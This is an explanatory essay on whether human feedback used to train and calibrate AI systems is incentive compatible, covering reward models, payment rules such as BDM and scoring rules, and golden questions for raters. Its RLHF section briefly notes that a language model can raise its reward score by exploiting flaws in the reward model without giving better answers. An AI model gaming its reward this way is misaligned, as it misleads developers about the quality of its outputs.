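# Incentive compatibility of human feedback used to calibrate AI systems

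## When a person's feedback has consequences for that person

Developers of AI systems learn what people want largely by asking them to choose. A person compares two chatbot answers, or two plans that a software agent might follow, and marks the better one. The developer then adjusts the system to produce more of what people marked. Economists have long used similar questions to measure what people value, and they worry about whether people have any reason to answer truthfully. They therefore usually carry out at least one of a subject's choices, so someone who picks a gamble may have to play it. A person comparing chatbot answers seldom gains or loses anything by picking one over the other.

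A question or a payment rule is incentive compatible when answering truthfully is the respondent's best choice. In AI development the respondent is a rater, meaning anyone who judges or compares AI outputs, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user. When developers use raters' answers to fit a system to people's preferences or attitudes, they often speak of calibrating it. (The same word has a statistical meaning, to do with the accuracy of probabilities, which plays no part here.)

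### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey it for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers written by people. Raters compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, since comparing answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns a number to any answer. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward answers with high numbers. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because a model that drifts too far can get higher numbers by exploiting flaws in the reward model without giving better answers.

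The step from comparisons to numbers usually relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, so comparisons can only determine the differences between scores. In training, the developer starts with the raters' choices and searches for the scores that make those choices most probable. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting difference is about 1.

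If 30 of every 100 raters click at random, the share choosing A drops to about 66 percent and the fitted difference to 0.67. Attentive raters who found the two answers closer in quality would produce the same data. Random clicking still leaves A ahead of B. Raters who save time by picking the longer answer without reading either do more damage, because their choices train the reward model to score length.

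A single reward model also averages over people who want different things. If one user likes formal answers and another likes casual ones, the two styles end up with nearly equal scores and neither user gets what they want, an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026). One remedy, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), is to write each user's reward as a weighted sum of base scores that all users share:

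$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_j \lambda_i^j \, \phi^j(x, y)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, each φ is a base score, and each λ is the weight that user i puts on that score. *LoRe* (2025) also keeps the base scores fixed for a new user and learns only that user's weights from a few examples.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer a user's weights from only 10 or 25 comparisons. In their simulations, intervals meant to contain the true weight 90 percent of the time did so 88.9 and 89.2 percent of the time. But the simulated users chose exactly as the method assumes, so the simulations did not test what happens when a real person is bored. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, skipped the weights and gave a language model a list of one person's 13 choices between gambles, then had it choose for that person from then on.

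### What makes a choice consequential

Most of this subject depends on a distinction between consequential and inconsequential survey questions, which the economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves drew in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions* (2010). They call a question consequential if respondents believe that their answers might influence a decision they care about. A question is inconsequential if the answer has no chance of influencing anything, or if the respondent doesn't care how the decision turns out. Any answer to an inconsequential question serves the respondent equally well.

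Suppose a respondent values A at $10 more than B, and answering "A" raises the chance of getting A by p. The truthful answer is then worth $10 × p more than the false one. That difference is $10 at p = 1 and ten cents at p = 0.01, which still favors the truth. At p = 0 it is zero. Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, prove more generally that in yes-or-no votes on a public good, truth is the best policy at any positive chance of influence, but not at zero.

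Their result requires that more support never make the proposal less likely to pass, that everyone be bound by the outcome, and that the vote not affect any other offer. The last condition is easy to break. A voter who prefers a proposed school budget to the current one may still vote against it, hoping that the school district will come back with a version the voter likes even better. The voter's stake in the outcome is then a reason to misreport their preference.

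Ten cents is enough to get an honest answer from a respondent who already knows which option is better, but it may not be enough to make someone spend a minute working that out. Carson and colleagues mention a variant that allows for this, in which answers get noisier as the chance of influencing the outcome falls. A small stake can therefore make respondents honest without making them careful, and a developer who wants feedback on long or technical answers needs both honesty and care.

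When people have no stake in the outcome of their feedback, theory doesn't predict whether they will lie or answer honestly. They may well answer honestly out of habit, courtesy or pride in the work. Carson and Groves also object to the word "hypothetical", since people use it both for questions about imagined situations and for questions whose answers change nothing. Much AI feedback is hypothetical only in the first sense, because the situation is made up but the answer goes into a real system.

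### Four stakes

The most common stake is pay for the task. A flat fee per comparison pays careless raters more per hour than careful ones, because they finish faster. Developers therefore add checks, so raters are paid partly for passing them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained with RLHF. OpenAI counted it against candidates if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time, which gave candidates a reason to predict what the researchers thought. In a project the same year, Anthropic did not filter its workers by agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. That removes the reason to imitate the researchers but does little to reward care. Developers have even fewer options with anonymous users, for whom *Users as Annotators* (2025) treats contracts,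 performance tests and golden questions (questions with a known answer, mixed in to check effort) as infeasible.

People can also have a stake in their feedback because they receive the option they choose. Economists rely on this in the laboratory, typically by drawing one of a subject's choices at random and carrying it out. Chatbot comparisons offer very little of this incentive. For example, Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, includes a ChatGPT screen that shows two answers side by side. The user can read both before choosing, so making the choice gives them almost nothing more.

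Feedback can also change a model that the rater will keep using. In the experiment by Ellis and Huang, the 13 training choices never paid out directly, but an agent fitted to them later chose among new gambles, and one of the agent's choices could set the subject's bonus. Anyone setting up a personal assistant is in much the same position and has high pivotality, meaning that one person's answers largely determine the result. A user who rates an answer from a mass-market chatbot may care just as much about the next version, but their rating is one of a great many.

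The last kind of stake is an effect on a model that other people will use. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked sets of four answers. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and adopted some changes. A participant who knew about this use had a small chance of influencing the models, subject to OpenAI's internal review. How much that chance mattered to participants depended on how much they cared what chatbots tell strangers. Some people care a lot, which can equally lead them to answer carefully or to exaggerate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists ideological motives, inattention and strategy among the things that may shape raters' answers.

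One person can have several of these stakes at once, and they may conflict. A paid rater who also uses the product may find the cautious answer annoying but still mark it as better because the researchers would.

### What the feedback is supposed to measure

Whether a rater's answer is truthful depends on the question. A comparison may be meant to elicit the rater's personal preference, a factual judgement, or an impartial view of what would be good for other people, and raters often can't tell which. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". As Coyne points out, this leaves raters unsure whether to apply company policy, their own understanding of those words, or the community's standards. Lambert lists as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

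The incentive economists favor, giving people what they choose, works well for personal preferences. People asked which flight or tone of voice they like have a reason to answer honestly if they will receive their choice, or an agent that chooses the same way. Paying them to agree with other raters would distort the results, since people with unusual tastes would earn more by hiding them.

When the judgement is factual, the rater should gain from being right. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which a user asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. One model names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking recent sources. Which answer the rater would enjoy receiving doesn't matter here, so giving them the one they prefer rewards nothing useful. When checking takes a few seconds, the rater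 may not need a stake, because getting it right takes almost no effort and getting it wrong brings no benefit. Medication dosage, one of Coyne's cases, is harder, because an honest rater without a stake may still not look it up.

Some questions that sound like matters of taste are factual, such as whether most people would find a song lyric offensive or whether an answer fits company policy. A developer can reward accuracy on either, provided the benchmark reflects most people's views in the first case and the company's policy in the second. Coyne calls it self-defeating to ask raters for community standards and then remove those who disagree with the designers.

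A personal stake can do harm when a developer wants impartial views. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people judge answers to prompts from an imagined user. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The manager would presumably prefer an answer that helps, but the criteria that participants rated highly included warning about the legal risks and challenging the stereotype. If the answer affected a rater's own job prospects, the developer would get the rater's self-interested preference instead of the impartial judgement it wanted. Courts keep judges away from their own lawsuits for the same reason. It seems appropriate to pay raters decently for their time and tell them that their answers will affect other people. Telling them this may be unnecessary, since raters with nothing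 to gain either way have no reason to distort their answers, but they also have no particular reason to think hard about them.

Developers can easily collect one kind of feedback and use it as another. OpenAI had participants rank answers by their own preference, then used the rankings to revise rules that apply to everyone. The company acknowledges this gap, saying its study was designed to reveal individual preferences on specific prompts and did not necessarily capture wider social factors such as political persuasion at scale. A larger stake wouldn't have closed the gap, because it would only have made people more careful in reporting what they personally liked.

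### The travel assistant

The clearest statement of the worry about missing stakes concerns agents that take risks on someone's behalf. It comes from Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, written with a grant from OpenAI. They imagine an assistant that books flights and needs to learn how much risk its user will accept, so it offers a choice:

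| Option | Short trip | Long trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: long layover | 0.4 chance of 14 hours | 0.6 chance of 16 hours | 15.2 hours |
| B: short layover | 0.4 chance of 8 hours | 0.6 chance of 20 hours | 15.2 hours |

The average travel time is 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 16 = 15.2 for A and 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 20 = 15.2 for B. A user who cared only about the average would be indifferent, so a preference for either one shows only the user's attitude to risk. B's two travel times are six times as far apart as A's, so a cautious user chooses A.

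A single answer shows whether the user is averse to risk, but not how averse. To measure that, the assistant can improve B step by step until the user switches to it. If it cuts the chance of the 20-hour trip to 0.4, B's average falls to 12.8 hours, and a user who still takes A is accepting a trip that is 2.4 hours longer on average to avoid the spread. Economists measure risk aversion with lists of gambles built this way.

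Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that choices between imaginary gambles are a valid method, meaning one that measures the attitude it is supposed to measure, because people choose differently when the outcome is real. Their main evidence is Holt and Laury's finding that subjects avoided risk more when they would actually receive the money. In a footnote, they extend the point to AI. Laboratory studies are usually incentive compatible because one randomly selected choice is carried out. The calibration stage of an AI system presumably won't be, so its data will be even less valid. If the error is in the direction Holt and Laury found, the assistant will take too much risk, for example by booking a short layover for people who would have paid to avoid it if they had been choosing for a real trip.

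The word "presumably" fairly marks this as a prediction about how companies will build such products. The footnote also fits a little awkwardly with the sentence it is attached to, which describes much of the experimental data on risk as hypothetical or played for low stakes. The more serious problem is the inference that nothing depends on a choice because nobody carries it out. The assistant will use the answer to the setup question when it books later trips, which makes the question consequential in Carson and Groves's terms, even though no airline books the trip in the question itself. The stake could even be larger than a laboratory's. If a user dislikes option B as much as two extra hours of travel, and a wrong answer leads the assistant to choose B for ten bookings, the user loses the equivalent of 20 hours, while the low-payoff gambles in Holt and Laury's list pay at most $3.85.

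That reply works only if users see that their answers affect what the assistant does later. Someone clicking through a setup screen may not believe that the answers do much, or may expect to correct the assistant later, and a bad connection in March is hard to trace back to a question answered in January. The footnote may therefore be right about many products, though for a slightly different reason than the one it gives. The incentive depends on whether the user believes that the answer will steer later decisions, and a developer can influence that belief without paying out any gambles.

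The same report also cites evidence that a question can be informative when nothing is at stake. Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 people in Germany how willing they were to take risks, and the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's general attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose a similar 0-to-10 question as the starting point for calibrating an agent. They advise trusting records of actual behavior and general self-reports more than choices between imaginary gambles. For developers who use such choices anyway, they recommend keeping them within the domain where the agent will act, settling for coarse categories, and making the questions resemble real decisions. They object to gamble questions partly because of the missing payment, but they also find that different ways of asking rank the same people differently by caution, which no payment rule would obviously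 fix.

A person's stated preferences are what they say they prefer, and their revealed preferences are what their choices imply. Whether the laboratory should be the standard depends partly on whether an agent should act as its user would act or as the user thinks, in advance, that they should act. Clatterbuck and colleagues leave this question open, saying that the answer may depend on the context and the agent's role. Suppose a traveler says "take the short layover", knowing that when the moment comes they always lose their nerve and pay for the safe route. If the agent is meant to copy behavior, the stated answer is an error that real consequences would help correct. If the agent is meant to do what the traveler endorses on reflection, it needs the stated answer, and putting the traveler under pressure would bring back the habit they hoped to escape. Ellis and Huang had to choose between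 these standards to score their agents, and they counted an agent as right when it matched what the subject later chose with money at stake.

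## Elicitation designs that reward truthful answers

Ellis and Huang were able to use paid choices as their benchmark because economists know how to pay for choices so that answering truthfully is the best strategy, at least in theory. The designs differ in whether they ask for a choice, a price, a probability or a vote. All of them need the answer to have a consequence. Usually the rater receives what they chose, or somebody later checks whether they were right.

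### Carrying out one choice at random

If a rater makes 50 choices and receives what they picked in all of them, the choices can interfere with each other. Ohio State University, in a short account of work by its economists, gives an example. A subject chooses between a left shoe and an apple, then between a right shoe and a banana. Most people would take fruit over a single shoe, but a pair of shoes is worth more than two pieces of fruit. The subject therefore takes a shoe both times, which wrongly suggests a preference for a single shoe over fruit. The same can happen with risk. Someone who hates risk may still pick a stock over a treasury bill in every question, because many stocks held together can be fairly safe. An assistant fitted to those choices would take too much risk.

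*Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) identifies which payment rules avoid the problem. The main one is random-choice payment, the usual laboratory practice of carrying out only one of a subject's choices, drawn at random. Suppose a rater answers 50 questions and prefers A to B on question 7. If the other 49 answers are fixed, the answer to question 7 matters only when that question is drawn, and then an honest rater gets A and a dishonest one gets B. Answering honestly is therefore never worse for the rater and is sometimes better, and the same reasoning applies to every question.

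The argument assumes only statewise monotonicity, which means that a person prefers one prospect to another if its result is at least as good however the draw turns out and better in at least one case. The person's attitude to risk doesn't matter. From this, Azrieli and colleagues prove that random-choice payment is essentially the only incentive compatible rule. Roughly, if the experimenter ever handed over two chosen things together, the subject's best answers would depend on how they valued the combination, which monotonicity doesn't restrict. Paying for every choice also works if the subject's favorites from each question together make the best bundle they could get. Chatbot answers to unrelated prompts probably meet this condition, but the flight and hotel for one trip don't, since a hotel in Rome is no use to someone flying to Paris.

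The drawback is that little money depends on each answer. With 50 comparisons, each has a 1/50 chance of counting. If a rater values the better answer at $5 more than the worse one, an honest choice gains them 10 cents on average. If two minutes of careful reading raise the rater's chance of picking the better answer from 50 to 90 percent, the reading adds 0.4 × $5 × 1/50 = 4 cents to their expected gain, or $1.20 an hour, so hardly anyone would do it for the money.

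The proof also assumes that an answer doesn't change the later questions. The travel assistant described earlier breaks this assumption, because it improves the short layover each time the user rejects it. A user who knows this, and knows that one of the choices will be carried out, has an incentive to keep rejecting the short layover until it becomes very attractive. The assistant would then overestimate how cautious the user is. The developer can prevent this by fixing the full list of questions in advance.

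Some people violate monotonicity because they treat the whole session as one gamble, so a safe answer to one question can make a risky answer to another more appealing. Seeing all the questions at once seems to encourage this. In the experiment reported in *Separated Decisions*, random-choice payment failed when subjects saw a whole list of gambles together, but worked when each row appeared on its own screen in random order. Subjects also switched back and forth between options more often with separate screens. *Separated Decisions* attributes this to inconsistency already present in their preferences, which the list had hidden, rather than to carelessness.

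Less reassuring evidence comes from an online experiment with three risky decisions and a perception task. In two of the four tasks, random-choice payment changed how often people picked each option, relative to making a single paid choice.

### Naming a price

A choice between two responses shows which one a rater prefers, but not by how much. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism (BDM), introduced in 1964, measures the strength of that preference in money. The rater starts with the worse response and bids the most they would pay to swap it for the better one. The developer then draws a price at random between $0 and $1. If the price is no higher than the bid, the rater gets the better response and pays the price drawn, not the bid. If the price is higher, the rater keeps the worse response and pays nothing.

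Suppose the swap is worth $0.60 to the rater. The bid affects only whether they buy, never what they pay. By bidding $0.60 they buy at every price that leaves them a gain and refuse every price that would mean a loss. A bid of $0.90 changes the result only when the price falls between $0.60 and $0.90, and then the rater pays more than the response is worth to them. This happens 30 percent of the time and costs 15 cents on average when it does, so the expected loss is 0.30 × $0.15 = 4.5 cents. A bid of $0.30 costs just as much, because the rater misses the bargains between $0.30 and $0.60. For any value v and bid b between 0 and 1, the expected loss is

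$$\frac{(b - v)^2}{2}$$

Because the error is squared, small errors cost almost nothing. A bid that is 10 cents off costs the rater half a cent. Even the rater who overbids by 50 percent loses only a quarter of the 18 cents that an honest bidder expects to gain.

Such losses barely penalize error. At $15 an hour, ten seconds of a rater's time are worth about 4 cents, so a rater who saves ten seconds by typing any plausible number, and loses 4.5 cents by bidding $0.90, roughly breaks even. If the developer asks 50 such questions and carries out only one, the loss from that bid falls to 0.09 cents per question, and guessing clearly pays better. The mechanism remains incentive compatible because the honest bid is still the best one, but its advantage may be too small for a rater to notice.

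The developer can offer responses worth more money or draw prices from a narrower range. With prices between $0.40 and $0.80, a bid 10 cents too high costs the rater 1.25 cents instead of half a cent. But to narrow the range, the developer needs a fair idea beforehand of what the response is worth to raters, and raters may take the range as a hint about its value.

### Paying for accurate probabilities

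Some judgements can be checked later. For example, a rater might estimate the probability that a piece of AI-written code contains a bug, and the developer might then test the code. A badly chosen payment rule can easily reward the rater for exaggerating. Suppose the rater reports a probability q and earns q dollars if there is a bug and 1 − q dollars if there isn't. A rater who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to earn $0.58 by reporting 0.7 but $0.70 by reporting 1.

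Under a proper scoring rule, the honest report has the highest expected payment. To derive one, let f(q) be the payment if there is a bug and g(q) the payment if there isn't. A rater who believes the probability is π expects πf(q) + (1 − π)g(q). For this to peak at the honest report, its slope must be zero at q = π, whatever π happens to be:

$$\pi f'(\pi) + (1 - \pi)\, g'(\pi) = 0$$

A simple solution is f′(q) = 2(1 − q) and g′(q) = −2q, because the two terms then cancel. Integrating, and setting the payment for a perfect report at $1, gives the quadratic scoring rule:

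$$f(q) = 1 - (1 - q)^2, \qquad g(q) = 1 - q^2$$

The rater's expected payment works out to

$$1 - \pi(1 - \pi) - (q - \pi)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only if the report is honest. The rater whose belief is 0.7 now expects $0.79 from reporting 0.7 and $0.70 from reporting 1.

This derivation assumes that a rater cares only about average pay. A cautious rater may prefer to report 0.5, which earns 75 cents whether or not there is a bug. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) proposes paying raters in chances to win a fixed prize, which in theory removes this incentive. The rater's error is (1 − q)² if there is a bug and q² if there isn't. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the error is smaller than that number. The chances of winning then equal the quadratic payments above. Since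 the rater either gets the prize or doesn't, anyone who wants it should maximize the chance of getting it, whatever their attitude to risk.

### Questions that may influence a decision

A developer that can neither deliver an outcome nor check a judgement can still let the answer influence a decision. Under the conditions set out earlier, a single yes-or-no vote on that decision can be incentive compatible, because voting against the option you prefer can only help the one you like less.

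This reasoning fails with three options. Suppose a developer asks users to pick the default tone of a chatbot: formal, casual or terse. One user likes formal best, accepts casual and hates terse. If few others want formal, a vote for it is wasted, so the user does better to vote for casual. This is why Carson and Groves favor the single yes-or-no question. With more options, the best answer generally depends on how the respondent expects others to answer, and voting theorists have proved that almost no vote-counting rule avoids this.

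Yes-or-no questions can also fail when a "yes" commits the respondent to nothing. If a developer asks "Would you pay for a voice mode?", someone with only a mild interest has reason to say yes, because that makes the feature more likely to appear and they can decide later whether to buy it. A charity that asks people whether they would donate to a new project has the same problem, since a "yes" helps start a project that other people may end up funding. Asking whether a new voice should replace the current one for everybody is safer, because users who vote yes can't opt out of the change if it is made.

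A developer can get more information from each person by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, provided that each answer affects only its own decision. Comparisons used to train a reward model don't meet this condition. All of a rater's answers go into one set of scores, so an answer about a poem may change how the model writes emails. Under random-choice payment, each answer determines one outcome for one person, which makes honesty much easier to guarantee.

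*Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014) tested two views of survey answers: that people always tell the truth, and that they do so only when it is in their interest. In a field experiment, people voted on whether to provide a public good, and the researchers varied the chance that the vote would count. The results fitted the second view. People voted in much the same way at every chance above zero, but differently when the vote could not count. The authors conclude that experiments with inconsequential questions reveal little about surveys that might influence policy. If they are right, such experiments also reveal little about how users answer when they know an assistant will act on what they say.

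A field experiment tested a series of yes-or-no choices, in versions ranging from binding payments to no direct financial consequences. Truthful answers seemed to require that participants saw more than a weak chance of influencing policy. This condition is slightly stricter than in theory, where any chance above zero is enough, and the difference matters for people who rate answers from mass-market chatbots.

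### Truthful rules and untruthful answers

The proofs above assume respondents who understand the payment rule and act on it. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tested this assumption for BDM. They gave each student a card worth $2 and asked for the lowest price at which the student would sell it back. Each card had a randomly drawn price hidden on it. Students who had asked for that price or less received it, and everyone else received $2. The best answer was therefore $2, whatever a student's tastes. On the first try, only about one in six students came within five cents of $2.

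Many of the errors made sense if the students thought they would be paid the price they named, since they would then have reason to ask for more than $2. Cason and Plott conclude that economists cannot simply infer preferences from choices, because a mistake about the rules can look like an unusual preference. If raters made the same mistake when evaluating AI answers, where nobody knows the true value in advance, the developer would have no way to notice.

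Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the results but doubted the explanation. They ran four versions of the task and found that the misunderstanding that explains the BDM answers can't also explain the answers in closely related versions. People clearly get BDM wrong, but the reason is less clear, so it is hard to write instructions that would prevent the mistakes.

Better explanations may not help in any case. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied the binarized scoring rule with groups of about 60 students. A computer picked a red or a blue urn with a known probability, such as 8 in 10 for red, and students reported the chance that it was red. The correct answer was on the screen. Everyone was competing for $8 prizes, and everyone had read that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning. Some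 students also saw how each possible report would affect their chances. With a true probability of 0.8, the chances of winning were as follows:

| Reported chance of red | If red | If blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 (true) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Students who saw the "if red" and "if blue" numbers but had to work out the overall chance themselves gave false reports 41.5 percent of the time. The rate was 21.7 percent for students given only a general assurance that accuracy was best, and 32.5 percent for a third group given a calculator that worked out the overall chance. Half of the students without numbers reported correctly in all ten rounds, compared with 15 percent of those with numbers.

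The numbers also pulled reports toward 0.5, probably because, as the table shows, changing a report from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the chance of winning in the unlikely case from 36 to 51 percent and lowers the overall chance by only one percentage point, worth 8 cents. One student described sticking to 50–50 because it gave a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn came up. In a separate test, Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs and let people choose among the pairs of winning chances. Most still didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance, so confusion about the question can't be the whole explanation. People either struggle to combine the two chances or like having some protection against the unlikely case.

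This pull would distort estimates of rare harms the most. A rater who thinks an answer has a 1 percent chance of causing harm, but reports 11 percent, also lowers their chance of winning by only one percentage point. The developer would then get an estimate eleven times as high as the rater's actual belief.

Leaving out the numbers may only work for a while. Another group started without them but learned after each round what chance of winning its reports had earned. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. A rater who does this kind of work for months and sees what each batch pays would presumably also start to make false reports more often.

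The distortion was large enough to change a research finding. When Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier study of gender and competition without showing the numbers, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When participants saw the numbers, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original urn data and confirmed the pull toward the center. Their reanalysis checks the analysis but doesn't show how other groups would behave.

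### Whether to keep the incentives

The urn experiment compared ways of explaining an incentive and had no group without one, so it doesn't show that developers should stop paying for accuracy. Even the students who did best knew that $8 was at stake and that accuracy improved their chances. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people reported beliefs more accurately when paid than when unpaid, and more accurately still under incentive compatible rules.

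A direct comparison with unpaid answers is less favorable to payment. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* reports an online experiment in which Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized scoring rule and a version of BDM with simply asking people what they believed. The theoretical advantages of the paid methods did not always produce better data. Most paid raters work online, so this experiment is probably closer to their situation than one in a university laboratory. However, the experimenters supplied the beliefs that participants reported. Payment could matter more when answers take effort to look up, as medication dosages do.

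One compromise is to keep the payment but explain less about it. When Danz and colleagues described in words how they awarded the prize but didn't give the chances of winning, the rate of false reports was 24.5 percent, close to the rate with no description. They are uneasy about hiding the rule completely, because hiding an incentive conflicts with the reason for using one. The students seemed less concerned, as only one of the 60 who could ask for the exact payment rule after the experiment did so. But this approach relies on trust, and raters who have had pay disputes with a platform may not believe its claim that honesty pays best.

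Another option is to ask raters for the most likely outcome instead of a probability. In the original study of gender and competition, participants earned $1 for correctly guessing their rank in a group of four. Their best strategy was to name the rank they thought most likely, which took no calculation and left no way to hedge. A developer could likewise pay raters for correctly predicting whether an expert will mark an answer as correct, misleading or wrong. But a rater who is 51 percent sure would give the same answer as one who is 99 percent sure, so this method works better for sorting outputs than for measuring small risks.

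Developers can also test a payment rule on their own raters before relying on it. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson distinguish indirect tests, which look at how people answer within a mechanism, from direct tests, which look at how they respond to its incentives. For an indirect test, a developer could include a few questions whose correct answer is on the screen, as with the urns. For a direct test, it could offer some raters the payoffs alone and see which they choose. Both tests would be cheap compared with a large round of data collection.

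### Which AI outputs a developer can deliver

Raters who have already read two texts, such as the two ChatGPT answers shown side by side, have little to gain from choosing one or from bidding for it under BDM. The developer therefore has to hold something back until after the choice. Raters could compare one-page samples of two travel plans and receive only the full plan they chose, or try two assistants for ten minutes and then use their choice for a month. Images and songs work too, if the rater gets a preview and wants to keep the finished version.

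The rater also has to want the result. A rater who isn't looking for a job has no use for a stranger's cover letter, even if the developer promises to give it to them. Letting raters bring their own prompts avoids this problem, but the developer gives up control over which subjects the feedback covers.

Actions are easier to deliver than text. An agent can book the chosen flight, and carrying out only a random sample of choices keeps the cost manageable. Carrying out one in 50 choices between $300 flights costs an average of $6 per comparison. Gambles cost even less, which helps explain why researchers like to use them to calibrate agents.

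When a judgement is factual, the developer can pay raters for being right. It can check code by running tests and a quoted court case by looking it up. For a medication dosage, it may need to pay a pharmacist to check. It can save money by having the pharmacist check one answer in ten, chosen at random after the rater has reported. Raters still earn the most on average by answering honestly, but the average reward for honesty is a tenth as large unless the developer raises the payment.

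Some outputs can't be evaluated with any of these methods. A developer can't reward a rater with working instructions for making a poison, and it wants to know whether the rater thinks a chatbot should give them, not whether the rater wants them. It also can't reward a rater with advice meant for an imagined manager who wants to avoid hiring women, because the rater isn't that manager. No later event would show whether a reply to a grieving stranger was kind enough. In such cases, the developer can give raters a credible chance to influence what the model does, with a yes-or-no question where possible, or use peer prediction, which pays raters according to how their answers relate to those of other raters.

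## Paying raters when no answer can be checked

When paid raters don't care which chatbot answer wins, carelessness is a bigger worry than lying. The developer can't see how carefully they read, and often has no correct answer to check their ratings against.

### A bonus for passing a test

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, treat this as a problem between a principal, the company, and an agent, the rater, whose effort the company can't observe. In one version of their model, the rater judges a share θ of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. On a question with a clear answer, the rater is right with probability

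$$\theta + \frac{1 - \theta}{2} = \frac{1 + \theta}{2}$$

Someone who is careful 80 percent of the time therefore gets 90 percent right. The company pays a base wage, mixes n golden questions into the work, and adds a bonus if the rater does well enough on them. The rater knows the rule and chooses the θ that best balances pay against effort.

Suppose a rater must answer 80 percent of the golden questions correctly to earn the bonus. With 25 golden questions, a rater who gets 90 percent right on average misses the bonus about 3.3 percent of the time. With 100 questions, the risk falls to less than 0.1 percent. If raters never changed their behavior, the company could make the test almost perfect with a moderate number of questions, because the chance of error falls exponentially as questions are added.

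But raters who are nearly certain of the bonus can afford to relax. With 100 questions, a rater can slip to 86 percent correct and still miss the bonus only about 3.6 percent of the time. The more questions the company adds, the closer to the pass mark a rater can safely work. The company can raise the mark to restore effort, but raters will again settle near it, where luck partly decides who passes. Liu and colleagues assume that raters dislike risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it. Compared with an ideal company that could see effort directly, the loss shrinks only in proportion to

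$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

Increasing the number of questions from 25 to 100 divides this by about 2.4. If the error rate fell exponentially with the number of questions, a test that erred one time in ten with 25 questions would err about once in 10,000 with 100.

Paying raters in proportion to their score reduces the loss faster than paying a bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *How Humans Help LLMs* that the loss under proportional pay shrinks as 1/n, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter. They prove that no other contract improves on this rate. Under proportional pay, one unlucky mistake costs a rater a few cents instead of the whole bonus. The slower rate for bonuses depends on raters being able to reduce their effort slightly. Frick, Iijima and Ishii had earlier found that the loss under bonuses shrinks exponentially when workers can only choose among a few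 fixed levels of effort.

### Choosing golden questions

Golden questions should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. To find them, Liu, Cai and colleagues run an existing reward model over the comparisons and keep those where its predicted probability is furthest from one half. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched more than 90 percent of the recorded choices in the tenth of comparisons with the most extreme probabilities. They suggest that human experts then review the candidates, which seems wise because raters would otherwise lose money for disagreeing with an older model even when it is wrong.

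They tried the method with 90 raters on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants. Each rater saw nine pairs of responses and picked the safer one in each. The raters earned £1 and were promised a £0.50 bonus if they correctly answered the two pairs that were golden questions. A rater who guessed at random would earn the bonus a quarter of the time, or 12.5p on average, so taking full care was worth another 37.5p, or about 4p per pair.

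Half the raters got two golden questions, each a pair of responses selected by the reward model. The other half got the same pairs with a sentence added to the prompt telling them which response to select, which was sometimes the harmful one. In one pair, about using social media to hurt an ex, a rater who skimmed the prompt and followed the task's instruction to pick the safer response would have lost the bonus.

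| Golden questions | Accuracy on other pairs, passed | Accuracy on other pairs, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With instruction in prompt | 90.3% | 83.3% |

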